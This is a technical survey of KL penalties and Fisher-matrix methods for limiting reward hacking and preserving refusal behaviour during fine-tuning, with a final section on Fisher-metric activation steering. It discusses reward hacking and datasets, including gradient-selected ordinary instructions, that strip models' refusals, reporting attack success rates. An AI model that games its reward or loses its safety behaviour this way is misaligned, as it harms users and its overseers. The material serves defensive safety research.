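Some developers have dropped the penalty where they can check answers automatically. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and explain that the penalty slows training and may not improve results. They propose penalising the squared length of the policy gradient instead, because they expect reward hacking to occur at sharp peaks of the reward. This beat a KL penalty in their experiments, which included a 0.5-billion-parameter model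 trained on school mathematics with another language model as judge. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas text is discrete, and it doesn't rule out broad regions where the reward is wrong. Their method also doesn't limit how far the model moves from the reference, so it can't replace the penalty for a developer who wants to preserve particular behaviour.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports that training reward can keep rising while accuracy on new problems collapses, even when answers can be checked. It adds samples from outside the current policy to prevent this, and notes that a policy can still settle on a few high-reward patterns under a KL penalty.

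A penalty also can't help when the reward misrepresents what people want on average. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) consider users who disagree and a training method that fits one reward model to all their comparisons. In the worst case, the best average satisfaction possible within a KL limit exceeds what this method achieves by a factor that grows exponentially with a parameter for how consistently each user picks the response they like better. A different method, which looks for a policy that wins a vote against any other policy within the same limit, keeps the worst-case factor to about half of that parameter.

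## Predicting and limiting the loss of safety behaviour in fine-tuning

A KL penalty compares the outputs of two models throughout training. Another method approximates this penalty by computing the Fisher matrix once, at the trusted model, and using it to penalise movement of the weights. Researchers first used this method to stop networks from forgetting earlier tasks. They have since applied it to fine-tuned language models, which can stop refusing harmful requests even when the new training data contain nothing harmful.

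### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in 2017. A network learns task A and ends with weights θ*. While learning task B, it minimises

L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)²,

where F_i is a diagonal entry of the Fisher matrix for task A and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is λ times the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence on task A's inputs, without the off-diagonal entries. Suppose task B alone would move a weight by 1, and its loss has curvature 1 in that weight. The penalised change is then 1/(1 + λF). With λ = 100, a weight with F = 0.09 moves by 0.10 and a weight with F = 0.001 moves by 0.91, so the network learns task B mainly with weights that task A hardly uses.

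Leaving out the off-diagonal entries can make the penalty for a weight change far too large or too small. If two weights feed the same logit and every entry of F is 1, raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, while raising both by 1 gives a quadratic penalty of 2. The diagonal penalty, with λ = 1, is 1 in both cases. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, add that EWC is very sensitive to its settings. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* points out that EWC also assumes one set of weights can be optimal for both tasks.

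*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that a quadratic formula for forgetting is exact when the network's features stay frozen. Even then, training can avoid all forgetting only if the two tasks use separate parts of the feature space.

Garg and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint. They store gradients from old tasks and try to remove from each natural-gradient step the part that overlaps with them under the old Fisher matrix. Their published formula generally does this only when the new task's Fisher matrix is the identity. For example, if a model has one weight, with a Fisher value of 2 on the new task and 1 on the old, and both gradients are 1, the step should be zero, but the formula gives a step that raises the loss. They report strong results on small image benchmarks, though these don't show how well the method would work on a language model.

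### From an old task to safety behaviour

The same quadratic form estimates lost safety behaviour if safety data replace task A's data. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by a distribution of prompts and ideal responses. The model's utility for the skill is the average log-probability it gives to those responses. If the base model already matches the ideal distribution, the utility lost in fine-tuning equals KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), averaged over the skill's prompts. For a small weight change d, this is about ½ dᵀFd, with F computed on the safety prompts.

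The assumption that the model matches the ideal is strong. Without it, the loss has a first-order term, and some fine-tuning would improve safety. Springer and colleagues offer a weaker condition in an appendix, but it still rules out a first-order term because it bounds the loss below by the same quadratic form minus a cubic remainder.

A more practical problem is that F is small wherever the model is confident. If fine-tuning takes the probability of a refusal from 0.999 to 0.5, the quadratic estimate of the divergence, computed in log-odds, is 0.024 nats, but the true divergence is 0.685 nats, almost 30 times as large. A penalty built on the starting Fisher matrix therefore gives the least protection to the refusals the model was surest about.

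*The Geometry of Forgetting* (Batra, Karuturi et al., ICML 2026) tested the quadratic estimate directly. Across 30 fine-tuning tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, the estimate explained 99.1% of the variance in actual degradation. The paper puts the quality of a diagonal approximation at 88.7% relative to the full matrix. Updates that move the weights further should do more damage under almost any measure, so before crediting the Fisher matrix with the 99.1% result, one would want to know how much variance the squared length of the update explains on its own. The estimate also predicts a change in log-probabilities, which may not track how often a model gives harmful answers.

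### The alignment instability condition

Springer and colleagues ask why fine-tuning on as few as 100 ordinary instructions can weaken a model's refusals. Earlier work had found that modifying a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, whereas modifying a random 3% made almost no difference. If safety depends on so few directions, an unrelated update should nearly always miss them, because a random update to a model with n parameters has only about d/n of its squared length in any fixed subspace of d dimensions. With d = 1,000 and n = 1.7 billion, that is less than a millionth.

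Real updates aren't random, which may be explanation enough. Springer and colleagues propose something more specific: the gradient can start at right angles to the sensitive directions and turn towards them as training proceeds. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the base model, H the Hessian of that loss, and P the projection onto the top d eigenvectors of the safety Fisher matrix F. The alignment instability condition holds with parameters (d, λ, γ, ε) if

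- the d-th eigenvalue of F is at least λ, and all the smaller ones add up to at most ε;
- |Pg| ≤ ε, so the gradient starts out almost free of the sensitive directions;
- |F^½ P H g| ≥ γ, so the gradient turns towards them.

The vector Hg appears because it describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, the weights after time t satisfy

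θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½ t² H g + terms of order t³.

Springer and colleagues derive two theorems from this. According to Theorem 6.2, the Fisher length of the movement inside the sensitive subspace is at least ½γt² − εt, minus a term of order t³. According to Theorem 6.1, the utility loss is at least half the square of that length, minus a remainder of third order in the total distance moved. They combine the two to claim that utility loss grows at least as fast as λγ²t⁴ early in training, and describe the degradation as "structurally inevitable".

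### Checking the fourth-power law

The proof breaks down for small t, which is where it is meant to apply. The total distance moved is about t|g|, so the remainder in Theorem 6.1 is of order t³. For small enough t that is larger than any multiple of t⁴, and the lower bound on the loss is negative. The appendix passes from "½|…|² − O(t³)" to growth of order γ²t⁴ without dealing with this. (The extra λ in the main text has no source in that proof, because γ already includes F^½.)

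The initial overlap causes a similar problem. The appendix gives its contribution as √λ_max εt, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of F. This is larger than ½γt² until t exceeds 2√λ_max ε/γ.

Springer and colleagues also let the sensitive subspace rotate during training, and say that this causes only constant-factor and lower-order corrections. But in their theorem the rotation subtracts ρt² from the bound, which is the same order as the main term, so the bound is useful only if γ > 2ρ, not γ > ρ as they write.

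The fourth-power law does hold in some cases, such as this model with two weights. Suppose the model refuses with probability 0.9, both weights start at 0, and w₂ adds directly to the log-odds of refusing. The fine-tuning loss near the start is −w₁ + w₁w₂. At first, training only increases w₁, which doesn't affect refusals. As w₁ grows, training also starts to lower w₂, by about ½t² after time t, so the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.011t⁴. The condition holds with ε = 0 and γ = 0.3.

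Either of two small changes to the model makes the law fail. The first adds 0.1w₂ to the loss, so the gradient slightly overlaps with the sensitive direction from the start. The second keeps the loss the same but makes the log-odds depend on w₂ + ½w₁². The gradient, Hessian and Fisher matrix at the starting point don't change, so the condition still holds with γ = 0.3, but the rise in ½w₁² now almost exactly cancels the fall in w₂.

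| Model | KL divergence at t = 0.2 (nats) | Growth as t goes from 0.01 to 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| No initial overlap | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 times |
| Initial overlap of 0.1 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.4 times |
| No overlap, log-odds depend on w₂ + ½w₁² | 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 256 times |

The last row is a counterexample, since the condition holds and the loss grows as t⁸.

A weaker statement still holds when the fine-tuning gradient has exactly zero Fisher length on the safety data. No safe response's log-probability then changes at first order in t, so the changes are of order t² or smaller and the divergence is of order t⁴ or smaller. The t⁴ coefficient depends on Hg and on the curvature of the network, which γ leaves out. Curvature can therefore move training into sensitive directions, but the condition does not guarantee that it will.

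Fourth-power growth also does less damage early on than the t² growth in divergence that any real overlap produces. A fourth-power curve would fit reports of models that stay safe for a while and then fail suddenly, but Springer and colleagues didn't measure safety over the course of training, so the exponent is untested. It would be easy to test by measuring the divergence on a fixed set of safety prompts at successive checkpoints and checking whether doubling the training time multiplies it by something closer to 4 or 16.

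Their criticism of existing defences needs a similar qualification. Filtering sensitive directions out of the gradient once, at the start, fails in the first version of the two-weight model, but filtering them out of every step keeps w₂ at exactly zero and leaves refusals unchanged. In the version with ½w₁², however, the per-step filter removes the cancellation, and refusals drift at order t⁴. Whether a filter based on a fixed subspace helps or hurts a network depends on curvature that the starting Fisher matrix doesn't contain.

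### The overlap score

In their experiments, Springer and colleagues treated each weight matrix separately. They took gradients on 100 safe completions from a public safety dataset, shortened each gradient to 4,096 numbers by random projection, and averaged the outer products. The result is an empirical Fisher matrix, because it uses the completions in the dataset. Its eigenvalues fell off steeply in every layer, which they take as confirmation that safety is low-rank. This is weak confirmation, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096 whether or not safety is low-rank.

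The overlap score for a fine-tuned model is vᵀF̂v, where v is the projected weight change and F̂ is the projected Fisher matrix. This score is twice the quadratic estimate of the lost utility.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a low-rank correction to each matrix. Three datasets were benign. Three were what they call "seemingly benign": bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and 100 ordinary instructions ("Alpaca, selected") that earlier researchers had picked by gradient matching because training on them breaks safety. The last was openly harmful. An AI judge scored each model's answers to 520 harmful queries from 1 (safe) to 5 (harmful).

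| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
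| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Harmful | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Two of the LLaMA LoRA runs scored 1.10 for harmfulness, against 1.11 for the base model, despite the text's claim that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness. In most of the other runs, fine-tuning on ordinary data made the models substantially more harmful, by an amount that depended heavily on the model. Full fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Qwen's score to 3.42 but LLaMA's only to 1.38.

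In full fine-tuning, the overlap score was clearly higher for the bad-advice and harmful datasets than for the benign ones. It did not clearly separate the selected Alpaca examples, although these raised LLaMA's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. This is the most important failure because the selected examples are the only risky set that looks innocent, whereas a person reading the data would have flagged the medical and financial advice. A low score also does not mean a model is safe. Mathematics was among the low-overlap datasets, yet it left Qwen nearly as harmful as the bad advice did.

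With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weight matrices, so the Fisher matrix of the original model becomes a poor guide.

Random projection may explain some of the trouble, as they acknowledge for the selected Alpaca set. Suppose a weight change d is orthogonal to a safety gradient g. After projection to 4,096 dimensions, their squared inner product averages |g|²|d|²/4,096 instead of zero. For a matrix with 16.8 million weights, that is 4,096 times the average for a random change before projection. The score of an unrelated change is therefore almost all noise. This noise grows with the squared size of the change, so the score may partly measure how far the weights moved.

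Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to assess risk using only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix. In their experiments, however, computing it requires the weight change, which is known only after fine-tuning. At that point it is simpler to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same 100 safety prompts and compute the KL divergence without approximation or projection, or to ask the fine-tuned model the 520 questions.

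A forecast before training would have to use the gradient g and its product with the Hessian, Hg. The curvature term has been called computationally prohibitive, which seems too pessimistic. Computing Hg takes a few times as much computation as one gradient, and the only other step is to take its inner products with the safety gradients. It is unclear whether such a forecast would stay accurate over hundreds of steps.

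### Guards built on the Fisher matrix

AlignGuard-LoRA, from Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, splits the LoRA update into a part ΔW_A in the span of the top eigenvectors of a Fisher matrix and a remainder ΔW_T. The training loss includes a Fisher penalty λ_A |F^½ ΔW_A|², a separate penalty on ΔW_T, and two terms that discourage the parts from overlapping.

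Das and colleagues define F from the gradients of the task loss, and they describe its large eigenvalues as marking directions relevant to the task. If the task gradient points along one weight and refusals depend on another, this F penalises changes to the first weight and leaves the second free to change, the reverse of what the method needs. They reply with an experiment in which small movements along the top eigenvectors sharply reduced refusals. Large movements in any direction that strongly affects the outputs might do the same, so the guard may work mainly by shrinking the update.

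They report up to 50% less loss of alignment on Llama 3 than with plain LoRA or full fine-tuning, neither of which tries to protect safety, at similar task performance. They also cite a lower fitting error for their forgetting curve (0.31 against 0.48 on scientific papers) as a sign of better retention, but that number measures how well the curve fits the data, not how much the model forgot. They concede that estimating F adds significant overhead and that the results depend on four interacting settings.

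*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) introduces AlignMerge, a method for combining the weights of several fine-tuned models without further training. Let δ be the merged model's change from the aligned base and Δ̄ the weighted average of the specialist models' changes. The objective has three terms: the squared distance between δ and Δ̄ under a Fisher matrix G for ordinary tasks; a penalty δᵀF_Aδ on changes along the top directions of F_A, a Fisher matrix appropriately computed from safety data; and a penalty if an alignment score falls below a set level.

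With only the distance to the specialists, the solution is δ = Δ̄ and G drops out, so the "Fisher–Rao barycentre" is an ordinary weighted average. Adding the safety penalty with weight λ gives

δ = (G + λF_A)⁻¹ G Δ̄.

The merged model keeps a fifth of the average change in a direction where G is 1, F_A is 4 and λ is 1, and all of it in a direction where F_A is zero.

On LLaMA-3 8B, 8.3% of AlignMerge's outputs were toxic, against 22.7% for plain averaging. The best competing methods don't use a Fisher matrix. SafeMerge, which replaces a layer's update if it points away from a safety-tuned model's, had a toxicity rate of 11.8%, and MergeAlign, which tunes the merging weights on synthetic safety data, had 10.5%. AlignMerge also lost less performance on ordinary tasks than either. Its toxicity rate rose to 14.7% without the Fisher penalty and to 13.9% without the alignment-score penalty, which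 involves no Fisher matrix. The two penalties therefore matter about equally, and removing either one makes AlignMerge's outputs toxic more often than those of SafeMerge or MergeAlign.

The geometric columns of the results are less reliable. They list a Fisher distance of zero between the unmerged base and the specialists, which by definition is possible only if the models are identical.

Batra and colleagues turn the quadratic form into a hard limit, defining safe updates as those with ½δᵀF_Aδ ≤ ε, an ellipsoid around the base model. If the fine-tuning loss is gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, the best update on the ellipsoid's surface solves (H + μF_A)δ = −g for some multiplier μ. This is EWC with the full matrix and a penalty strength chosen to meet the limit. They call the task performance given up this way the alignment tax. They use the same geometry to make a model forget chosen facts, and report beating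 strong baselines on forgetting, retained knowledge and preserved alignment.

### The output-routing explanation

Another explanation is that the damage is localized. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on benign instructions and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Versions with extra safety training started at 0%, but after full fine-tuning on 100 instructions (about 25 updates), the rates were between 59.6% and 85.7%.

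They rule out one popular explanation, that a few benign examples with unusual gradients cause the damage. Choosing the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety lowered the attack success rate in five of six comparisons, but never below 52%. This fits the part of Springer and colleagues' argument that survives, because it shows that a low initial overlap guarantees little. Harsh settings could also explain the result without any geometry. After 5,000 benign instructions, LLaMA's score on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6% to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

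Guo and colleagues computed the empirical Fisher matrix of each block on 100 safety inputs and, as a control, 100 science questions. The largest eigenvalue made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 for safety and 27% for science. Extra safety training reduced the safety eigenvalues about a hundredfold, so the aligned model looked flat on safety inputs, whereas Springer and colleagues describe alignment as lying in sharply curved directions. Benign fine-tuning after this training raised the top safety eigenvalue in the last layer's output projection 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model still recognises harmful requests, but the late layers that route this recognition to a refusal have become fragile.

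The rise and fall may be weaker evidence about curvature than it seems. The empirical Fisher here uses refusals as labels, so it shrinks as the model learns to refuse and grows when that training is undone, regardless of any change in the geometry. In a yes/no model with log-odds as the parameter, it is 10⁻⁶ when the probability of refusing is 0.999 and 0.25 when it is 0.5. The safety inputs also came from the safety training set. This doesn't explain why the increase is confined to the last layers, which is the more interesting part of the finding.

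Their causal test adds little on that point. They copied the aligned model's activations into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time, and copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. But the final activation almost completely determines the output, so copying it would restore refusals wherever the damage lay. The ease of repair is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the 100-instruction runs, and 50 did so after the 5,000-instruction runs. Starting the reply with a fixed apology, without retraining, cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one LLaMA model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

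### Protection without a Fisher matrix

These repairs set a demanding standard for the Fisher guards. Plain LoRA is another measure that takes little compute. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning the standard LLaMA model on 100 instructions led to an attack success rate of 2.4% with LoRA, against 75.4% with full fine-tuning, and LoRA kept MMLU at 68.2%. With 5,000 instructions, LoRA's attack success rate was 44.8%. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer that looks for flat regions of the loss, had a rate of 63.3% with 100 instructions. LoRA also doesn't protect every model, as Springer and colleagues' results for the smaller Qwen3 show.

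The other obvious alternative is to penalise the KL divergence itself. Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, vary the strength of that penalty with the risk of each batch. A critic gives the batch a score s between 0 and 1, and the training loss is

(1 − β) × ordinary loss + β KL(model ‖ reference), with β = β_min + (β_max − β_min)s.

The critic is either a linear classifier on the model's activations, which needs little computation, or a separate language model that reads the outputs.

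Without a defence, fine-tuning five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples led to attack success rates of about 97%. The adaptive penalty kept the rates between 1.7% and 9.1%, a simpler method with a fixed constraint kept them between 4.3% and 14.0%, and three other published defences left them between 59% and 89%. When every example is harmful, a large β means the model hardly trains on the data, so low rates are to be expected, and dropping the flagged examples might work just as well. Benign data is the harder case, because the critic has nothing to flag and the penalty stays weak.

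The penalty also applies only to the prompts in the fine-tuning data. The main advantage of a Fisher matrix computed on safety prompts is that it covers situations absent from that data. One can get the same coverage by storing the reference model's next-token distributions on a hundred safety prompts and penalising divergence from them during training.

| Method | Extra computation | Reported result | Compared with |
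|---|---|---|---|
| AlignGuard-LoRA | Fisher matrix and its eigenvectors | Up to 50% less alignment loss | Plain LoRA and full fine-tuning |
| AlignMerge | Two Fisher matrices and repeated alignment scoring | 8.3% toxic outputs | 10.5% for the best rival without a Fisher matrix |
| Ten safety examples | Almost none | 0% attack success after 100 benign instructions | 60–86% without repair |
| Adaptive KL penalty | Reference model and critic on each batch | 2–9% attack success on harmful data | 4–14% for a fixed constraint |

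The rows come from different models, data and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A direct comparison is still missing. It would fine-tune one model on benign data with a Fisher penalty, with a KL penalty on the same safety prompts, and with those prompts mixed into the training data. EWC is clearly useful when the old data are gone, but a developer fine-tuning a chat model can nearly always find ten examples of a polite refusal.

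## The Fisher metric on a model's internal activations

People can change a model's behavior by fine-tuning its weights or by editing its activations while it runs. An activation is the vector that a layer computes for each token, and in a typical 8-billion-parameter model it has 4,096 entries. Activation steering adds another vector to it, often the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of texts, such as true and false statements.

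*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a steering vector that works at one layer can fail at another, and that its effect varies between prompts and sometimes reverses. It attributes these failures to the assumption, made by the most popular methods, that a step of a given length disturbs the model equally whatever its direction.

### Why ordinary distance is arbitrary

Suppose we multiply one entry of an activation by 1,000 and divide the weights that later layers apply to it by 1,000. The model's outputs stay the same, but distances between activations change greatly. Picozzi points out more generally that any invertible linear change of the activations leaves all outputs unchanged if the later layers compensate for it.

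Even when the weights are fixed, the length of a change to the activations is as poor a guide to its effect on the output as the length of a weight change is. A long change that raises every logit equally leaves the output probabilities the same, while a short one can change the model's answer.

### The metric at the last layer

Let h be the model's last activation, after final normalization. Each token t has an output vector w_t, and its logit is the inner product h·w_t. The next-token distributions therefore form a family parameterized by h, and we can compute its Fisher matrix in the usual way.

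The log-probability of token t is h·w_t minus the logarithm of the sum of all the exponentiated logits. Its gradient with respect to h, the score, is w_t − w̄, where w̄ is the average word vector under the model's probabilities. The average outer product of the score with itself is

G = Σ p_t (w_t − w̄)(w_t − w̄)ᵀ,

which is the covariance of the output word vectors under the model's next-token probabilities. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, gives this derivation. For a small change d in the activation, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ dᵀGd, so a direction matters only if the plausible next words differ along it.

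For example, suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has three words, with word vectors (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". At the activation (−2.25, −0.05), the logits are 2.25, −2.25 and −0.05, which give probabilities of 0.90, 0.01 and 0.09. Under these probabilities, the average word vector is (−0.89, 0.09). Its first entry has a variance of 0.118, its second has a variance of 0.082, and their covariance is 0.080.

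The steps (0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, −0.2) have the same Euclidean length, but the first causes a KL divergence of 0.0080 nats and the second only 0.0009. The second step lowers the logits of "father" and "friend" equally, so only "mother" becomes more likely relative to them, and "mother" has very little probability to begin with.

### Two coordinate systems

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, extend this picture to steps of any size. Let A(h) be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, which is a convex function of h. Then

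KL(p_h ‖ p_h′) = A(h′) − A(h) − ∇A(h)·(h′ − h).

The right-hand side is the gap at h′ between the function A and its tangent plane at h. This gap is called a Bregman divergence. The second derivative of A is G, so for a small step the gap is ½ dᵀGd, as before.

The gradient ∇A(h) is the average word vector w̄. Each distribution the model can produce therefore has two sets of coordinates, the activation h and the "dual" coordinates w̄, and a straight line in one set is usually a curve in the other. At the midpoint between two activations, each word's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the ends, which favours words that are plausible at both. At the midpoint in the dual coordinates, the probabilities are roughly the ordinary average.

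Suppose one context gives "Paris" a probability of 0.79, "Berlin" 0.01 and "the" 0.20, and another context swaps the two cities. Halfway between the activations, "the" rises to 0.53 and each city has 0.24. Halfway between the dual coordinates, "the" stays at 0.20 and each city has 0.40. Park and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image-and-caption model, where the activation midway between "a black dog" and "a white dog" strongly favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog.

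They describe the dual line as a mixture of the two distributions, but this is exact only if the model can produce the mixture. Their language model has a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens and activations with about 2,000 entries, so it usually can't. The dual midpoint is then the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from the mixture among those the model can produce.

### Dual steering

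A linear probe is a vector β whose inner product with an activation, β·h, predicts whether some concept is present. A simple way to steer towards the concept is to add β to h. Park and colleagues argue that β is the wrong kind of vector to add to h. If we multiply an entry of h by 10, we must divide the matching entry of β by 10 to get the same score, so the effect of adding β depends on the units of h. Dual steering adds β to the average word vector instead of to h.

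This choice causes the least disturbance, in the sense that it minimizes KL(p_h ‖ p_h′) among all activations h′ with a given probe score. As a function of h′, this divergence is A(h′) − w̄·h′ plus a constant, and its gradient is w̄′ − w̄. At the constrained minimum the gradient must be a multiple of β, so the average word vector moves in the direction of β.

In the three-word example, take β to be the vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father", which is (2, 0). Adding a multiple of β to the average word vector transfers probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" alone. Adding it to the activation doesn't:

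| | "father" | "mother" | "friend" | KL from the start (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.900 | 0.010 | 0.090 | – |
| Add β to h until "mother" equals "father" | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.322 | 0.73 |
| Dual steering to the same point | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.090 | 0.58 |

The leak to "friend" is temporary. If steering continues until "mother" has a probability of 0.90 and "father" 0.01, both methods reach the same activation.

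Park and colleagues prove that dual steering also changes everything outside the concept as little as possible if all the word pairs that express the concept have the same odds and the probe score determines the concept's probability. They find that the second condition fails in practice, since steered activations usually have a lower concept probability than natural activations with the same score.

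Each dual step solves (G + αI)v = β, moves the activation along v, and recomputes G for the next step. This is the damped natural-gradient solve with the probe β in place of the loss gradient. Without damping, the equation often has no solution, because G contains no information about words with negligible probability. For example, if only "father" and "uncle" have non-negligible probability, no combination of those two word vectors points towards "mother". With damping, the steps first make the model's prediction less certain.

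The dual steering experiments used Gemma-3-4B, an open language model, with over 300 word pairs for changes such as "maintain" to "maintains" or English to French. They also used MetaCLIP-2, an image-and-caption model, with changes such as carrots to broccoli. Each run continued until the concept's probability reached 0.9999. The experiments tracked the total probability of the word pairs, the KL divergence for everything outside the concept, and changes in the ranking of the other words. In the main comparisons, including English to French, dual steering did better on all three measures than adding the probe to the activation. With a context ending "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", adding the probe moved much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to", while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" to "maintains".

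Dual steering's advantage over common practice is smaller than this suggests. When the probe was the standard steering vector, the difference between average activations, plain addition also kept the outside divergence low for several concepts. Dual steering's remaining advantage there was in better preserving the ranking of the other words. The experiments changed only the last layer's activations, whereas people usually steer at earlier layers.

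### Carrying the metric back to earlier layers

FishBack, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, extends the metric to any layer ℓ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the last activation with respect to the activation at layer ℓ. A small change d at that layer changes the last activation by about Jd, so the KL divergence is about ½ dᵀG_ℓd with G_ℓ = JᵀGJ. The gradient of the probe score at layer ℓ is q = Jᵀβ. To raise the score by ρ with the least divergence, one minimizes ½ dᵀG_ℓd subject to q·d = ρ, and the solution is

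d = ρ G_ℓ⁻¹q / (qᵀG_ℓ⁻¹q).

This is the natural-gradient derivation with the goal and the budget swapped. If G_ℓ were the identity, the step would point along q.

A step along the concept's gradient q causes (qᵀG_ℓq)(qᵀG_ℓ⁻¹q)/(qᵀq)² times as much divergence as the best step. If G_ℓ has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, this factor is 25.5 when q is split equally between the two eigenvectors and 1 when q lies along either of them. Correcting for the geometry therefore helps only if q has components along eigenvectors with different eigenvalues.

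Wang and colleagues computed G_ℓ exactly for GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 entries. At the four layers they tested, the best approximation of G_ℓ by a multiple of the identity had a relative error of at least 98%. An error of 98% means that about 30 directions account for most of the metric. The largest eigenvalue was 50 to 95 million times the smallest, so the factor above could exceed 10 million.

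The measured gains were far smaller. Wang and colleagues tested three verb changes (to the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense) and raised the concept's probability to four set levels. At each level, they compared the methods' KL divergence among words outside the concept. The table gives the median ratio of another method's divergence to FishBack's, so values above 1 favour FishBack. The figures for the two larger models cover their early and middle layers.

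| Rival | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of average activations | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Difference between two single prompts | 6.52 | 3.50 | 2.93 |
| Same procedure, step along q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |
| Best of five rivals, chosen for each case | 1.25 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

FishBack still lost about 30% of its comparisons with the difference of average activations. At the deepest layers tested on the two larger models, about three quarters of the way through the network, its advantage over a step along q was no longer significant. The comparisons include only cases where both methods reached the target. On Qwen3-8B, FishBack reached 68% to 75% of targets, depending on the layer, and the step along q reached 23% to 36%.

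The direction they tested isn't quite the one in the formula. To guarantee progress towards the target, they fixed its cosine with q at 0.3 on GPT-2 Small and 0.5 on the larger models, and took only the remaining component from the solve. On the larger models, the solved direction typically had a cosine with q of 0.68 to 0.87, so the applied step turned further from q than the theory recommends. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the tested direction is the best, and the formula itself might do better.

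Picozzi used the solved direction, recomputing it after each step, and found that plain gradient steps accumulated 11 to 127 times as much KL divergence for the same change in the objective. The two studies' results probably also differ because Wang and colleagues measured only changes among words outside the concept.

### Uses in checking and correcting a model

Someone checking a model can use the metric to rank its internal features by their effect on the output. Picozzi tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Across 303 tests that each removed one feature from a 410-million-parameter model, the quadratic estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the true KL divergence, compared with 0.896 for the feature's activation strength. For a single feature, removing it and rerunning the model is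 simpler and gives the exact divergence. The metric is more useful for comparing thousands of features or finding a sensitive direction that nobody has named.

In *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) compared changes to activations along the top eigenvectors of the metric with equally long changes at right angles to them. At almost every layer, the changes along the top eigenvectors caused orders of magnitude more KL divergence. But a change that causes a large divergence can make the model's prediction better or worse. The gradient alone predicted the change in the model's loss on the actual next word almost as well as the gradient and the metric together, and the metric alone did much worse.

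The experiment most relevant to correcting a model is Picozzi's attempt to build updates that work on new prompts. Picozzi computed each update from four prompts, using a metric averaged over four reference prompts on which the model's behaviour should stay the same, and applied the update to eight new prompts. The updates were meant to make four models, with between 410 million and 1.5 billion parameters, prefer true statements and be less sycophantic. The average change was in the intended direction in all 24 settings. On the reference prompts, the updates caused about a third to a sixth as much KL divergence over whole continuations as plain steering did.

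The preservation test was lenient because the continuations came from the same four reference prompts that defined the metric, so it doesn't show how much the update disturbed other text. Picozzi notes that the geometry can't determine which behaviour to change, so people still have to choose the objective, and a poor probe for truthfulness will steer the model efficiently towards the wrong thing.

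### What next-token sensitivity misses

In the three-word example, the step (0.2, −0.2) had little effect because it mainly promoted "mother", which had a probability of 0.01. If that word were the start of a dangerous answer, the direction that promotes it would rank near the bottom under the metric. As with weight changes, the quadratic estimate is far too small when a rare word becomes common. Moving by (3, −3) raises the probability of "mother" to 0.80 and produces a KL divergence of 1.55 nats, but the estimate is only 0.18.

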